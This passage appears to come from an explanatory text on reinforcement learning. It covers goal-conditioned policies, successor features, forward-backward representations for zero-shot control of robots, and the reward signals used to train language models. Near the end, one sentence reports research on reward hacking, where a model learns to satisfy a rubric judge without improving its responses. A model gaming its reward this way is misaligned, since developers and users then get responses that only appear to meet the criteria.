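Here p(g|s, a) is the probability that the agent, after taking action a in state s, will be in state g at a future moment chosen in this way, and p(g) is how often g comes up overall. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the one that makes g most likely.

Suppose the three-room robot has always chosen its moves by tossing a coin. The probability of finding it in C at such a future moment is 0.436 after it goes right from B and 0.254 after it goes left. The robot is in C a third of the time overall, so the scores are about 0.27 for right and −0.27 for left. The higher score for right indicates the direction of C, even though the robot has never tried to go there or received a reward.

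Eysenbach and colleagues proved that p(g|s, a) is a Q function whose reward is (1 − γ) times the probability of being in g at the next step. The method is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has to write or compute. But the choice of examples still determines the kind of task the agent learns, which is to "go to that goal and stay there".

The critic's scores reflect the behaviour that produced the data, including runs towards other goals, rather than the best possible behaviour. The agent therefore has to improve its policy, collect new runs and train the critic again. To prove that this process converges, Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some of the examples.

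### Deeper networks

Reinforcement learning has usually relied on small networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, made the networks in contrastive reinforcement learning much deeper and tested them on ten simulated tasks. The agents received no demonstrations and had to explore from scratch. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

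| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance tended to jump at a particular depth that differed between tasks. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Performance in that maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, but training took 134 hours instead of about 3. Several other goal-conditioned algorithms gained little or nothing from extra depth.

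Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method by changing how the policy receives the goal, while keeping networks of the usual depth. If the goal is behind a wall, a straight line to its coordinates passes through the wall. Their policy instead receives the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's internal representation, which can reflect the route around the wall.

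This change raised the success rate on seven of nine tasks, where success meant entering the goal region at least once. The largest gain was on an easy pushing task, from 4% to 55%. Success rates on harder tasks remained low. The humanoid reached the goal in the U-shaped maze in 8% of runs, compared with none for the standard method, and a four-legged robot reached the goal in the hardest maze in 16% of runs.

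### Learning from fixed datasets

In other applications, the agent can't explore and has to learn from recorded runs. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of tests for this setting, with 85 datasets that contain states and actions but no rewards. At first, many of the tests were too hard for every method. The best of six algorithms guided a humanoid through a giant maze in 12% of runs, and none could arrange four cubes.

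Long routes are hard because the value of a distant goal depends on a long chain of other estimates, each of which can be wrong. Jeon and Lee shorten the chain by splitting each recorded route at its midpoint w and using the fact that values multiply along it:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The algorithm splits each half again until only single steps remain, then learns the values of short stretches before the longer ones that contain them. A route of 1,024 steps needs 10 levels of combination, whereas a method that works back one step at a time needs 1,023. A second part of the training combines pieces of different runs to find shorter routes. When Jeon and Lee trained long stretches first, the success rate in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%.

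The next table compares their success rates with the best earlier result on five of the hardest tasks. In the puzzles, a robot arm presses buttons in a grid until all their colours match a target. Each press changes the colour of the button and its neighbours.

| Task | Best earlier method | Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the giant maze | 79% | 93% |
| Puzzle with 4 × 5 buttons | 97% | 100% |
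| Puzzle with 4 × 6 buttons | 55% | 87% |
| Arranging four cubes | 74% | 37% |
| Arranging eight cubes | 15% | 5% |

These datasets contain up to a billion steps, far more than the original ones, so part of the improvement since 2024 comes from more data rather than better algorithms. A hierarchical method, which breaks the problem into intermediate goals, did best on both cube tasks. Those tasks involve fewer steps than the giant maze, so length alone does not explain their difficulty.

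Results on other manipulation tasks are also mixed. In one OGBench task, the robot may have to unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it again. The new method in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 51% for the best older method and 19% for contrastive reinforcement learning. On a different benchmark, which requires four such subtasks in a row, Jeon and Lee's agent completed all four in only 8% of runs. Wang and colleagues found that deeper networks, which helped greatly when agents could explore, usually brought no benefit on fixed datasets.

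Many of these methods also assume that an action always has the same result, so they can treat a lucky outcome as a reliable route. Park and colleagues built a maze with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. A method that learns distances reached the goal in 86% of runs in an ordinary maze of the same size, but in only 4% with the teleporters. Jeon and Lee's multiplication rule has the same weakness, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

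### Goals unlike those in training

A policy network produces an action for any goal it receives, even one its training did not prepare it for. The agent may still reach a new goal if training covered every part of the route and only the combination is new. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point, then gave it goals up to 6 units away around a wall. A 4-layer network could reach only the nearest of these goals, 4 units away, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest.

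Goal-conditioned policies are still unreliable at combining familiar routes into longer ones. In OGBench's large maze, contrastive reinforcement learning succeeded in 83% of runs with a four-legged robot when the dataset contained long trips, but in 11% when it contained only short ones that the agent had to join together. A hierarchical method's success rate fell less, from 91% to 67%, but in the giant maze it fell from 65% to 2%.

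A larger network cannot make up for training data that leave out part of the environment. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep and explored widely, but both learners did badly when the collector was shallow and explored poorly.

An agent can also generalize in the wrong way. In a maze where the robot first had to move away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even though a wall stood between them. The 64-layer critic gave high values along the actual route. A robot with the shallow critic would head for the wall with no sign of an error.

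OGBench defines a goal as a complete state, so a person who wants a cube in a drawer must also specify the angles of the robot's joints, and may choose a combination that the robot cannot reach. OGBench also provides versions of the tasks in which the goal includes only what matters for success. These goals are easier to specify, but the designer has to decide in advance what might matter. For example, if goals consist only of positions, a person can't tell the robot which way to face.

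The policy also depends on the transitions it learned, so it may need retraining when the environment changes, though not when only the goal does. For example, if somebody locks the door between B and C, the three-room robot will keep trying to go right whenever its goal is C.

### Tasks that are not goals

Many tasks cannot be stated as a place to reach. Suppose the three-room robot should stay out of B. The best policy is to go left in A and right in C, which keeps the robot against an end wall. No row of the nine-pair table contains both moves, because the robot leaves C when the goal is A, leaves A when the goal is C, and leaves both when the goal is B.

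A goal also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. On the slippery floor, a robot whose only goal is the far side will always squeeze past the table and bump it, because it might get stuck on the detour. Recording contact in the state solves this here too, if the goal becomes "on the far side without having touched anything". But the designer has to think of this before training, and every such addition increases the number of states and goals that training must cover.

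Trade-offs are harder to include in a goal. A delivery robot may have to choose between a faster route and a slower one that uses less energy, and a destination does not specify how much energy a saved minute is worth. The designer could add the battery level to the goal, for example "in C with the battery at least half full", but this only sets a minimum charge and does not specify how to trade energy against time above it.

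Maintenance tasks have no final state. An agent that must avoid hunger, for example, has to keep moving between food and water. Staying at a goal is also a different skill from reaching it. On a harder pushing task, Swaminathan and colleagues compared two versions of their method. One pursued only the final goal during training, while the other also practised reaching intermediate targets and holding them. The version trained only on the final goal succeeded in 69% of runs, compared with 48% for the other, but after first reaching the goal it kept the object there for only 39% of the remaining steps, compared with 66%.

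A second program can make a goal-conditioned policy do more by changing its goal during the run. It could keep the robot out of B by always setting the goal to the end room the robot is in, or send the hungry agent to food and water in turn. But somebody has to write that program or train it with its own reward. Di Ventura and colleagues treat goal-conditioned learning as a special case of a broader approach, in which the policy takes an arbitrary reward function as input instead of a single goal state.

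## Computing the value of a new reward from stored predictions

To handle any reward function, an agent needs to know how often each way of behaving will take it to each state. If it has stored these predictions, it can use simple arithmetic to compute the value of each way of behaving under a new reward function. The designer still has to supply a reward function for every new task, but the agent doesn't have to relearn its values from experience.

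### The successor representation

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed storing such predictions in a table M, called the successor representation. For a given policy, the entry M(s, s⁺) is the expected number of visits to state s⁺ by an agent that starts in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ.

Under "always right", a robot that starts in A is in A at the first step, in B at the second and in C from then on. Its row of the table is therefore 1, 0.9 and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The other rows follow in the same way:

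| Starting room | Visits to A, B and C under "always right" | Visits to A, B and C under "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.9, 8.1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 9 | 9, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1, 0.9, 1 |

Each set of three numbers adds up to 10, because the robot is always in some room and the discount factors sum to 1/(1 − 0.9).

Every visit to a room earns the reward there, so the value of a policy is

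V(s) = M(s, A) r(A) + M(s, B) r(B) + M(s, C) r(C)

or V = Mr for short. With a reward of 1 in C, "always right" is worth 8.1, 9 and 10, as before. If the designer moves the reward to A, the same table immediately gives 1, 0 and 0.

The robot can learn M without any reward, because M satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which the visits from s are one visit to s plus γ times the visits from the next state. Suppose the robot follows "always right", starting with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.5. A step from C into the wall moves row C halfway towards (0, 0, 1), to (0, 0, 0.5). A step from B to C then moves row B halfway towards (0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 0.5), to (0, 0.5, 0.225). This is ordinary value learning with three made-up rewards, one for being in each room.

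M describes only one policy, whereas an agent can use a transition model to plan any behaviour. M also becomes outdated when the transitions change, as a goal-conditioned policy does.

### Combining old policies

Suppose the designer sets a third task, with a reward of 1 in B and 0 elsewhere. Using the two tables, the designer can calculate that each old policy is worth 1 from B, because the robot collects one reward as it leaves and never returns. But the best policy returns to B every second step and is worth 5.26. Evaluating the old policies under a new reward therefore does not reveal the best new policy. The designer could store a table for every possible policy with three rooms, but with twenty there would be too many policies.

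Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to get more out of a few stored policies, which they called generalized policy improvement. For each action, the agent works out what it would earn by taking that action once and then following each of the stored policies. It keeps the highest of these predictions, takes the action for which that number is largest, and repeats the calculation in the next state. For the third task, the predictions are:

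| Room and first action | Then "always right" | Then "always left" | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A, right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, left | 1.81 | 1 | 1.81 |
| B, right | 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| C, left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, right | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The robot goes right in A, left in C and either way in B, so it passes through B every second step. This policy is optimal, although neither old policy ever returned to B. No prediction in the table is higher than 1.81 because each is calculated for a robot that follows one old policy after its next move. The robot earns 5.26 because it chooses again at every step.

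The predictions for "always right" would have been enough for this task, since the robot could use them alone to choose right in A and left in B and C, but they are not enough when the reward is in A. From C, going left and then always right earns nothing, and neither does going right, because neither plan reaches A. If the robot breaks this tie by going right, it stays in C forever. If it has also stored the predictions for "always left", going left from C is worth 8.1 and going right is worth 7.29, so it heads for A.

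Barreto and colleagues proved that if the predictions are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. An agent that uses the rule for one step and then commits to the stored policy that looks best does at least as well as one that commits immediately, because it could have made the same choice. The same argument applies to each later step, so an agent that always uses the rule also does at least as well. If the predicted values can be wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse than a stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for the robot.

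### Features instead of states

A table with a column for every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe each step by a short list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action a in s and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is then

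Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

In the three-room example, there is one feature for being in each room, and w lists the rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot has two features, one for deliveries and one for scratched walls. It predicts 20 deliveries and 3 scratches under a fast policy, and 14 deliveries and no scratches under a careful one. With a weight of 1 on deliveries and −1 on scratches, the fast policy is worth 17 and the careful one 14. If the owner changes the weight on scratches to −4, the fast policy's value falls to 8 and the careful one's stays at 14. If the robot isn't given the weights, it can estimate them by linear regression from the rewards it receives, which is much easier than learning long-run values.

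Barreto and colleagues also bounded how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one. If w describes the new task and w₁, w₂ and so on describe the tasks for which the agent has stored optimal policies, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ φₘₐₓ × (distance from w to the nearest stored wⱼ) + ε ]

where φₘₐₓ is the largest possible length of a feature list. This expresses the sensible idea that an agent should do well on tasks similar to those it knows. As a numerical guarantee it is weak. In the three rooms, φₘₐₓ is 1 and the distance between any two of the three tasks is √2, so with exact predictions the bound is about 28, although no policy can lose more than 10. The actual loss on the third task was 0. To guarantee a loss below 1, the new weights would have to be within 0.05 of an old set.

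In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moved through four connected rooms, collecting objects of three kinds on the way to a goal. After every 20,000 steps, each kind of object received a new random reward between −1 and 1, so the agent might have to avoid objects it had previously collected. Over 250 tasks, the agent with successor features earned more than twice as much on average as one that reused its old policies in a simpler way. The simpler agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. The combined policy gave the agent with successor features a good start on each task, and the agent kept learning from there.

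In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 target positions and also improved at reaching 8 others. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had effectively built the possible tasks into them.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

An agent with a list of stored policies has to compare all of them at every step, and the list may not include a suitable one. A network can instead take the weights w as input and predict the successor features of the policy that is best for those weights. Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced this approach, called universal successor features, in 2019.

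Computing the value of a new reward from stored predictions is an example of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains before anyone specifies the final reward and must then act well as soon as it receives one. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude further training and planning with a learned model, since both create behaviour the agent had not stored. The definition also excludes "substantial computation", but researchers have not agreed on how much that is. Di Ventura and colleagues suggest a strict standard, under which the computation needed to find a policy must not grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. Universal successor features meet this standard, but generalized policy improvement does not.

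Universal successor features still need good features. Usually someone chooses the features, or trains a network to produce them, before the agent learns ψ. This step determines which rewards the agent can represent, and it may produce features whose long-run totals are hard to predict.

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021 to learn the features and the predictions together. The method trains two networks, each of which produces a list of d numbers. The forward network, F(s, a, z), describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π_z. The backward network, B(s⁺), describes the state s⁺ as a destination. The list z, which also has d numbers, specifies the policy. Training aims to make the product of the two networks' outputs match the expected visits:

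F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ≈ M_z(s, a, s⁺) / ρ(s⁺)

Here M_z counts visits under π_z, and ρ(s⁺) is how common s⁺ is in the training data. Dividing by ρ makes the method usable for continuous states, where the chance of visiting any exact state is zero. The critic in contrastive reinforcement learning learns a similar ratio.

To find the value of an action under a new reward r, multiply the expected visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results. Since F(s, a, z) does not depend on s⁺, it comes out of the sum:

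Q_z(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [ Σ ρ(s⁺) B(s⁺) r(s⁺) ]

The bracket is the average of B times the reward over the training data, and it gives the list z for the new task. To compute z, a program evaluates the reward on a sample of stored states, multiplies each result by that state's B and takes the mean.

The policy π_z chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If F and B are exact and z is computed from the reward r, this product is the policy's Q value under r. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own Q values, so these values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal for r. The agent needs no trial and error or planning to find this policy.

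For the robot, suppose each room makes up a third of the data, and let the function B assign (3, 0, 0) to room A, (0, 3, 0) to room B and (0, 0, 3) to room C. For a reward of 1 in room B, the average gives z = (0, 1, 0), which is the list of rewards for the three rooms. If π_z moves back and forth between rooms A and B, then F for going left from room B is (4.74, 5.26, 0), the expected visits to each room. The dot product of F and z gives a value of 5.26. With only three states, this is the successor representation in another form. The method is useful because d can be far smaller than the number of states.

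### Training the two networks

The training data are steps from s to s′ under some action a. For each step, the algorithm also draws an unrelated state s⁺ from the data and a random z, and lets a′ be the action that π_z would take in s′. It then adjusts F and B to reduce

average of [ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺) ]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The bars mark copies of the networks that stay fixed during the adjustment. The squared term pushes the expected visits from s towards γ times the expected visits from s′. On its own, it would be smallest if every prediction were zero. The last term prevents this by raising the prediction for s′, the state that the agent actually reached. (This version counts visits from the next state onward, while the tables above also count the starting state.)

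The formula comes from the Bellman equation for visits. Used directly, that equation gives an error with a term that is 1/ρ(s⁺) when s′ and s⁺ are exactly the same state and zero otherwise. This term is useless for continuous data, because two states almost never coincide and ρ is unknown. Expanding the square solves the problem, because the product of this term with F · B averages to F(s, a, z) · B(s′), and the other terms containing it do not affect the adjustment.

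Researchers often add a penalty that keeps the d outputs of B from duplicating one another. For robots whose actions are continuous, they also often add a separate policy network, which learns to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z. None of this training uses the eventual task's reward. However, each random z stands for some reward function, so Di Ventura and colleagues call the training "pseudo reward-free".

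### A humanoid robot that takes rewards as prompts

Meta Motivo, a model from Meta, uses the method to control a simulated human body. Its training algorithm, FB-CPR, trains a network called a discriminator to tell the agent's movements from recorded human ones, and gives the policy a bonus for movements that look human.

Li, Luo and colleagues (*BFM-Zero*, 2025) adapted this algorithm to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. They trained the model in 1,024 parallel simulations with about 2.4 hours of recorded movement. F and B received full information about the simulated robot, but the policy received only what the real robot's sensors could measure, along with a short history. To prepare the policy for the real world, they varied masses and friction in the simulations, added sensor noise and pushed the robot at random. They also penalized behaviour that might damage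 the robot or that the simulator models badly, such as pushing joints to their limits. The policy therefore maximizes F · z plus fixed terms for human-like movement and safety, so its behaviour for a new reward is a compromise between that reward and the fixed terms.

A person can set z, a vector of 256 numbers, in several ways. For a reward function, a program multiplies B of each of 400,000 stored states by the reward in that state, then averages the results. For a target pose, z is B of that pose. The averaging formula gives the same result, apart from scale, when only that pose has a reward. To make the robot imitate a movement, a program keeps updating z from the next few frames of the movement.

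In simulation, Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards, including ones for walking sideways, turning, crouching, raising the arms and combinations of these. Each reward was at most 1 per step for 500 steps. The model averaged a total of 222, compared with 299 for an idealized version with full information and no random variation in the simulator. The difference was much smaller for reaching poses and imitating movements, where the model's errors were 11% and 2% larger than the idealized version's.

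Computing z is part of the difficulty with rewards. The average depends on which states the program happens to sample, and for a reward for standing still, a few samples led to very poor policies. States from the human recordings gave better results than states from the robot's own practice for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, but worse results for crouching and turning.

In a separate test, lengthening z from 32 to 512 numbers raised the average score from 214 to 307, but lengthening it to 1,024 lowered the score to 252. When the researchers searched directly for a better z on selected tasks, the largest model matched or beat those with 32 and 256 numbers. It had learned suitable policies, but the averaging formula had not produced the z values for them.

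A single model made the real robot walk at requested speeds, sit, crouch and raise its arms in response to simple reward functions. Adding two reward functions made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. Adding rewards adds the corresponding lists z, because the formula is an average. Li and colleagues demonstrated these behaviors but did not score them. They measured how closely the robot imitated six movements, and its average error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the varied simulation.

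They also attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso, which changed the transitions. With the original z, the robot failed to balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. After a search in simulation for a better z, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same networks. The search needed new simulated experience, so this goes beyond zero-shot use.

### Collecting data without human recordings

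Large collections of recorded movement are not available for four-legged robots. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a forward-backward model for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, using only data that it collected itself in simulation. They first explored by following policies with random values of z. The data became less and less varied, and the robot dragged its feet. A penalty for unnatural movement reduced the dragging but made exploration even worse, probably because standing still incurred little penalty.

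Hu and colleagues then estimated how common each visited state was and sent the robot mainly towards rare ones. On 17 tasks that required moving at a given velocity, this method had the best average result of the exploration methods they compared, with the clearest gains at high speeds. On tasks that required tilting the body, it did better at large angles but worse at small ones, which random exploration already covered well. The real robot also followed joystick commands, which a program turned into rewards for velocity, tilt and height. For example, it could walk forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees.

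The preparation still depended partly on the tasks, however. The researchers looked for rare velocities for the velocity tasks and rare orientations for the tilting tasks. They chose these quantities because estimates of how common a state is become less accurate as more measurements are used to describe it. They also expect the robot to struggle with behaviour far outside its data.

### What the designer still has to supply

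Someone has to turn "crouch" into a formula, such as one that rewards the robot for keeping its pelvis about 25 cm above the ground. A program must also be able to compute that formula from the stored states. If the states record only the robot's body, for example, the program can't compute a reward for holding a cup level.

Rare rewards are another difficulty. If one stored state in 100,000 earns a reward, a sample of 400,000 contains about four such states, and z depends entirely on them.

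A mistake in the reward still leads to the wrong behaviour, but finding the mistake takes less computation. A designer who works by trial and error can test a new reward by computing an average instead of training another agent. The same would work for the 80 candidate rewards that Eureka's language model generates, provided that a trained forward-backward model already covers the behaviour the task needs.

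### Where the errors come from

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the possible loss into three parts:

- Inference error arises when the agent fails to find the right policy from what it has stored, as when the robot has stored only "always right" and the reward is in A.
- Reward error arises when the features cannot represent the new reward.
- Approximation error arises when the learned predictions are wrong.

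Reward error can leave the robot with no task at all. Suppose the robot has a single feature, equal to −1 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. A positive weight represents a preference for C, and a negative weight represents a preference for A. If the reward is in B, the best-fitting weight is 0, so the fitted reward is 0 everywhere, as if there were no reward.

Smaller errors in the fitted reward can also matter. For successor features with generalized policy improvement, a fitted reward that is wrong by at most 0.1 per step adds 0.1 × 2/(1 − γ) to the bound. This equals 2 for the robot, but 10 with BFM-Zero's discount factor of 0.98.

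Forward-backward representations need no features chosen in advance and have no separate reward error, but with a small d they cannot represent all the visits correctly. Di Ventura and colleagues count this as inference error, and they measured each type of error in a grid with 104 squares. As d grew, the features could represent more rewards and forward-backward inference error fell, but approximation error grew for both universal successor features and forward-backward representations. With a fixed number of stored policies, generalized policy improvement had more inference error as d grew, because the same policies had to cover a larger range of tasks. The methods had similar total errors.

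Approximation error is easy to detect when a prediction is impossible. An expected number of visits can't be negative, but in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that existing forward-backward models made many negative predictions and others that were far too large. They attributed these errors to networks that were too simple in design and to training that relied on predictions for actions absent from the data. Making the original networks larger did not help, but changing their design and keeping the policy close to actions in the data brought most predictions into a reasonable range.

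### Which rewards to practise on

The choice of random rewards during training also matters. Most methods draw z uniformly from all directions, but an agent's body can produce only a limited range of behaviour. If the feature totals the agent can achieve vary in only 5 directions, a random z with 50 numbers has on average 10% of its squared length in those directions, and one with 1,000 numbers has 0.5%. Under most random rewards, all policies therefore earn nearly the same, so the agent learns little about which is better.

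Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, proved that these differences between policies shrink as the number of dimensions grows. To counter this, they take short stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features in each, and use the direction of the total as z. The agent then trains on rewards that favour recorded behaviour. On three simulated bodies, this improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20%. With 750 or more dimensions, uniform sampling almost completely failed on two of the bodies, while the new method remained fairly stable. Mixing in uniformly drawn rewards generally made the results worse.

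The method favours behaviour that is common in the data, so it may neglect behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded. Bendib and colleagues also note that no choice of training rewards can recover a reward that the features do not represent. All their tests involved locomotion, so the gain may not carry over to tasks such as handling objects.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Forward-backward representations, even exact ones, are guaranteed to work only for tasks that a Markov reward function can express. If the right action depends on the past, the designer has to add memory to the state before training. Some tasks also need a random policy, as the plant-watering task did.

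Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler example in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. An agent has one state and two actions, and its task is to use both actions equally often. For every ordinary reward function, some policy that always takes the same action is optimal. A forward-backward model can therefore be exact and still not contain the policy that picks each action with equal probability.

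One version of the model adds a bonus for randomness during training, so that it learns random policies as well as nearly deterministic ones. The length of z controls the randomness, from a policy that chooses uniformly among actions at length zero to an almost deterministic one at a length close to 1. Bagatella and colleagues proved that an exact model of this kind contains a nearly optimal policy for any objective that is a differentiable function of the expected visits.

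The averaging formula cannot find that policy, because there is no reward to average. Instead, the algorithm draws 1,024 values of z, estimates the visits each would produce, and keeps the one with the best score. In a test environment where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there, the new model scored 0.90 at spreading its visits evenly, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. On ordinary rewards, both scored 0.99. For these results, the algorithm used an additional network to predict visits. When it predicted them using only F and B, the new model's score for spreading its visits evenly fell to 0.49.

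## Rewards and instructions in language models

A goal-conditioned robot accepts goals only in the form its designer chose before training, while a language model accepts its task in ordinary words. A user can ask for a translation of a letter, then a summary, then a shorter summary that leaves out the prices, and nobody has to write a reward function for any of these requests. The developer used reward functions earlier, to train the model to respond well to a wide range of prompts.

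### Text generation as an MDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the end of the text, with no randomness. The run ends when the model writes a special end-of-response token, and the complete response then earns a reward. All earlier tokens earn 0. *Hista and Numca* (2026) gives the same description with a discount factor of 1, but its states also include the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

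Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the reward is 1 for a response that ends with 408 and 0 for any other. The value of a state is then the probability that the model will give the right answer from there. If the model has written "17 × 24 = 340 +" and would finish correctly 80% of the time, the value is 0.8. If it then writes 58 instead of 68, the value might fall to 0.1, because the model would have to correct the mistake. A learning algorithm receives only the final 0 or 1 and has to infer which of perhaps thousands of tokens led to that result.

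The transitions are known exactly, but value iteration is still infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens. The state is the text itself, which contains the whole history, so the designer doesn't have to add memory, unlike in the two-button task. A reward can depend on anything in the text, such as whether the model asked a question before it gave advice.

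*CPGD* (2025) also describes a simpler MDP in which the whole response is a single action and the run ends after one step. A response gets the same return in both versions when only its last token earns a reward and there is no discounting.

Some training runs include text that the model did not write. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on how one such model was built, describes runs in which the model's messages alternate with replies from an environment, such as the output of a program the model has just run. These replies become part of the state, so the model has to learn what its actions lead to.

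### Changing the task with words

The prompt is part of the state, and it specifies the task as the goal does in a goal-conditioned policy. "Translate this letter into French" and "Summarize this letter" are two starting states in one very large MDP. During training, a single reward function R(x, y) scores the response y to the prompt x, so a good French translation scores well after the translation request and badly after the summary request. After training, the developer stops changing the model and no longer needs to compute R. The user supplies x and the model produces y.

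Words can describe tasks that a goal state cannot. A user could tell a robot controlled by a language model to stay out of room B, or to take the route that saves energy unless it adds more than five minutes.

The model may still do the wrong thing. Its response to an unfamiliar instruction depends on what it learned from other prompts. It receives no reward that would correct a misunderstanding, so the user has to notice the mistake and write another prompt. How well instructions work therefore depends on which rewards the developer used in training and how well the model generalizes from them to new prompts.

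### Where the training reward comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and for open-ended conversation its reward usually comes from people's comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r(x, y) that fits these choices. It assumes, like the earlier formula for comparing two runs, that the probability of choosing a response rises with its lead in score. If people chose y₁ over y₂, the training loss for that comparison is

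loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose the reward model gives y₁ a score of 2 and y₂ a score of 0.5. It predicts that people will choose y₁ with probability 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if they choose y₁ and 1.70 if they choose y₂, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the loss nor which response scores highest.

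A reward model is most reliable for responses like the ones people compared. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, adds part of this penalty to every token's reward as the term β log π_ref, where π_ref is the token's probability under the reference model, so the reward no longer comes only at the end. With β = 0.1, the term lowers the reward by 0.07 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and by 0.69 for one with a probability of 0.001. The rest of the penalty acts as a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied.

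For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, so no reward model is needed. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model produces several solutions to a problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

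Many requests have no answer that a program can check, but a list of criteria may still apply to the response. In rubric-based training, another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and these judgments are combined into one reward. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines and −4 for stating a wrong dose. If the reward is the total divided by the highest possible total, a response that does all three earns (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5.

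Either experts or a model can write the criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had OpenAI models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 items for each prompt in medicine and science. Marking is cheap on a small scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge model cost about $12 for 50 training steps on prompts with about seven expert criteria each. The number of test responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and responses became a third shorter. The 30 comes from the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts, so it probably overstates the improvement, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric score as a proxy, since a model can learn to satisfy the judge without improving the response.

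One project can combine several kinds of reward. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for problems with a single correct answer, test cases for code, and a reward model trained on comparisons for search tasks. For math answers that can be written in several valid forms, it trains another model to judge whether a response is equivalent to the reference solution.

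### Building a new kind of task

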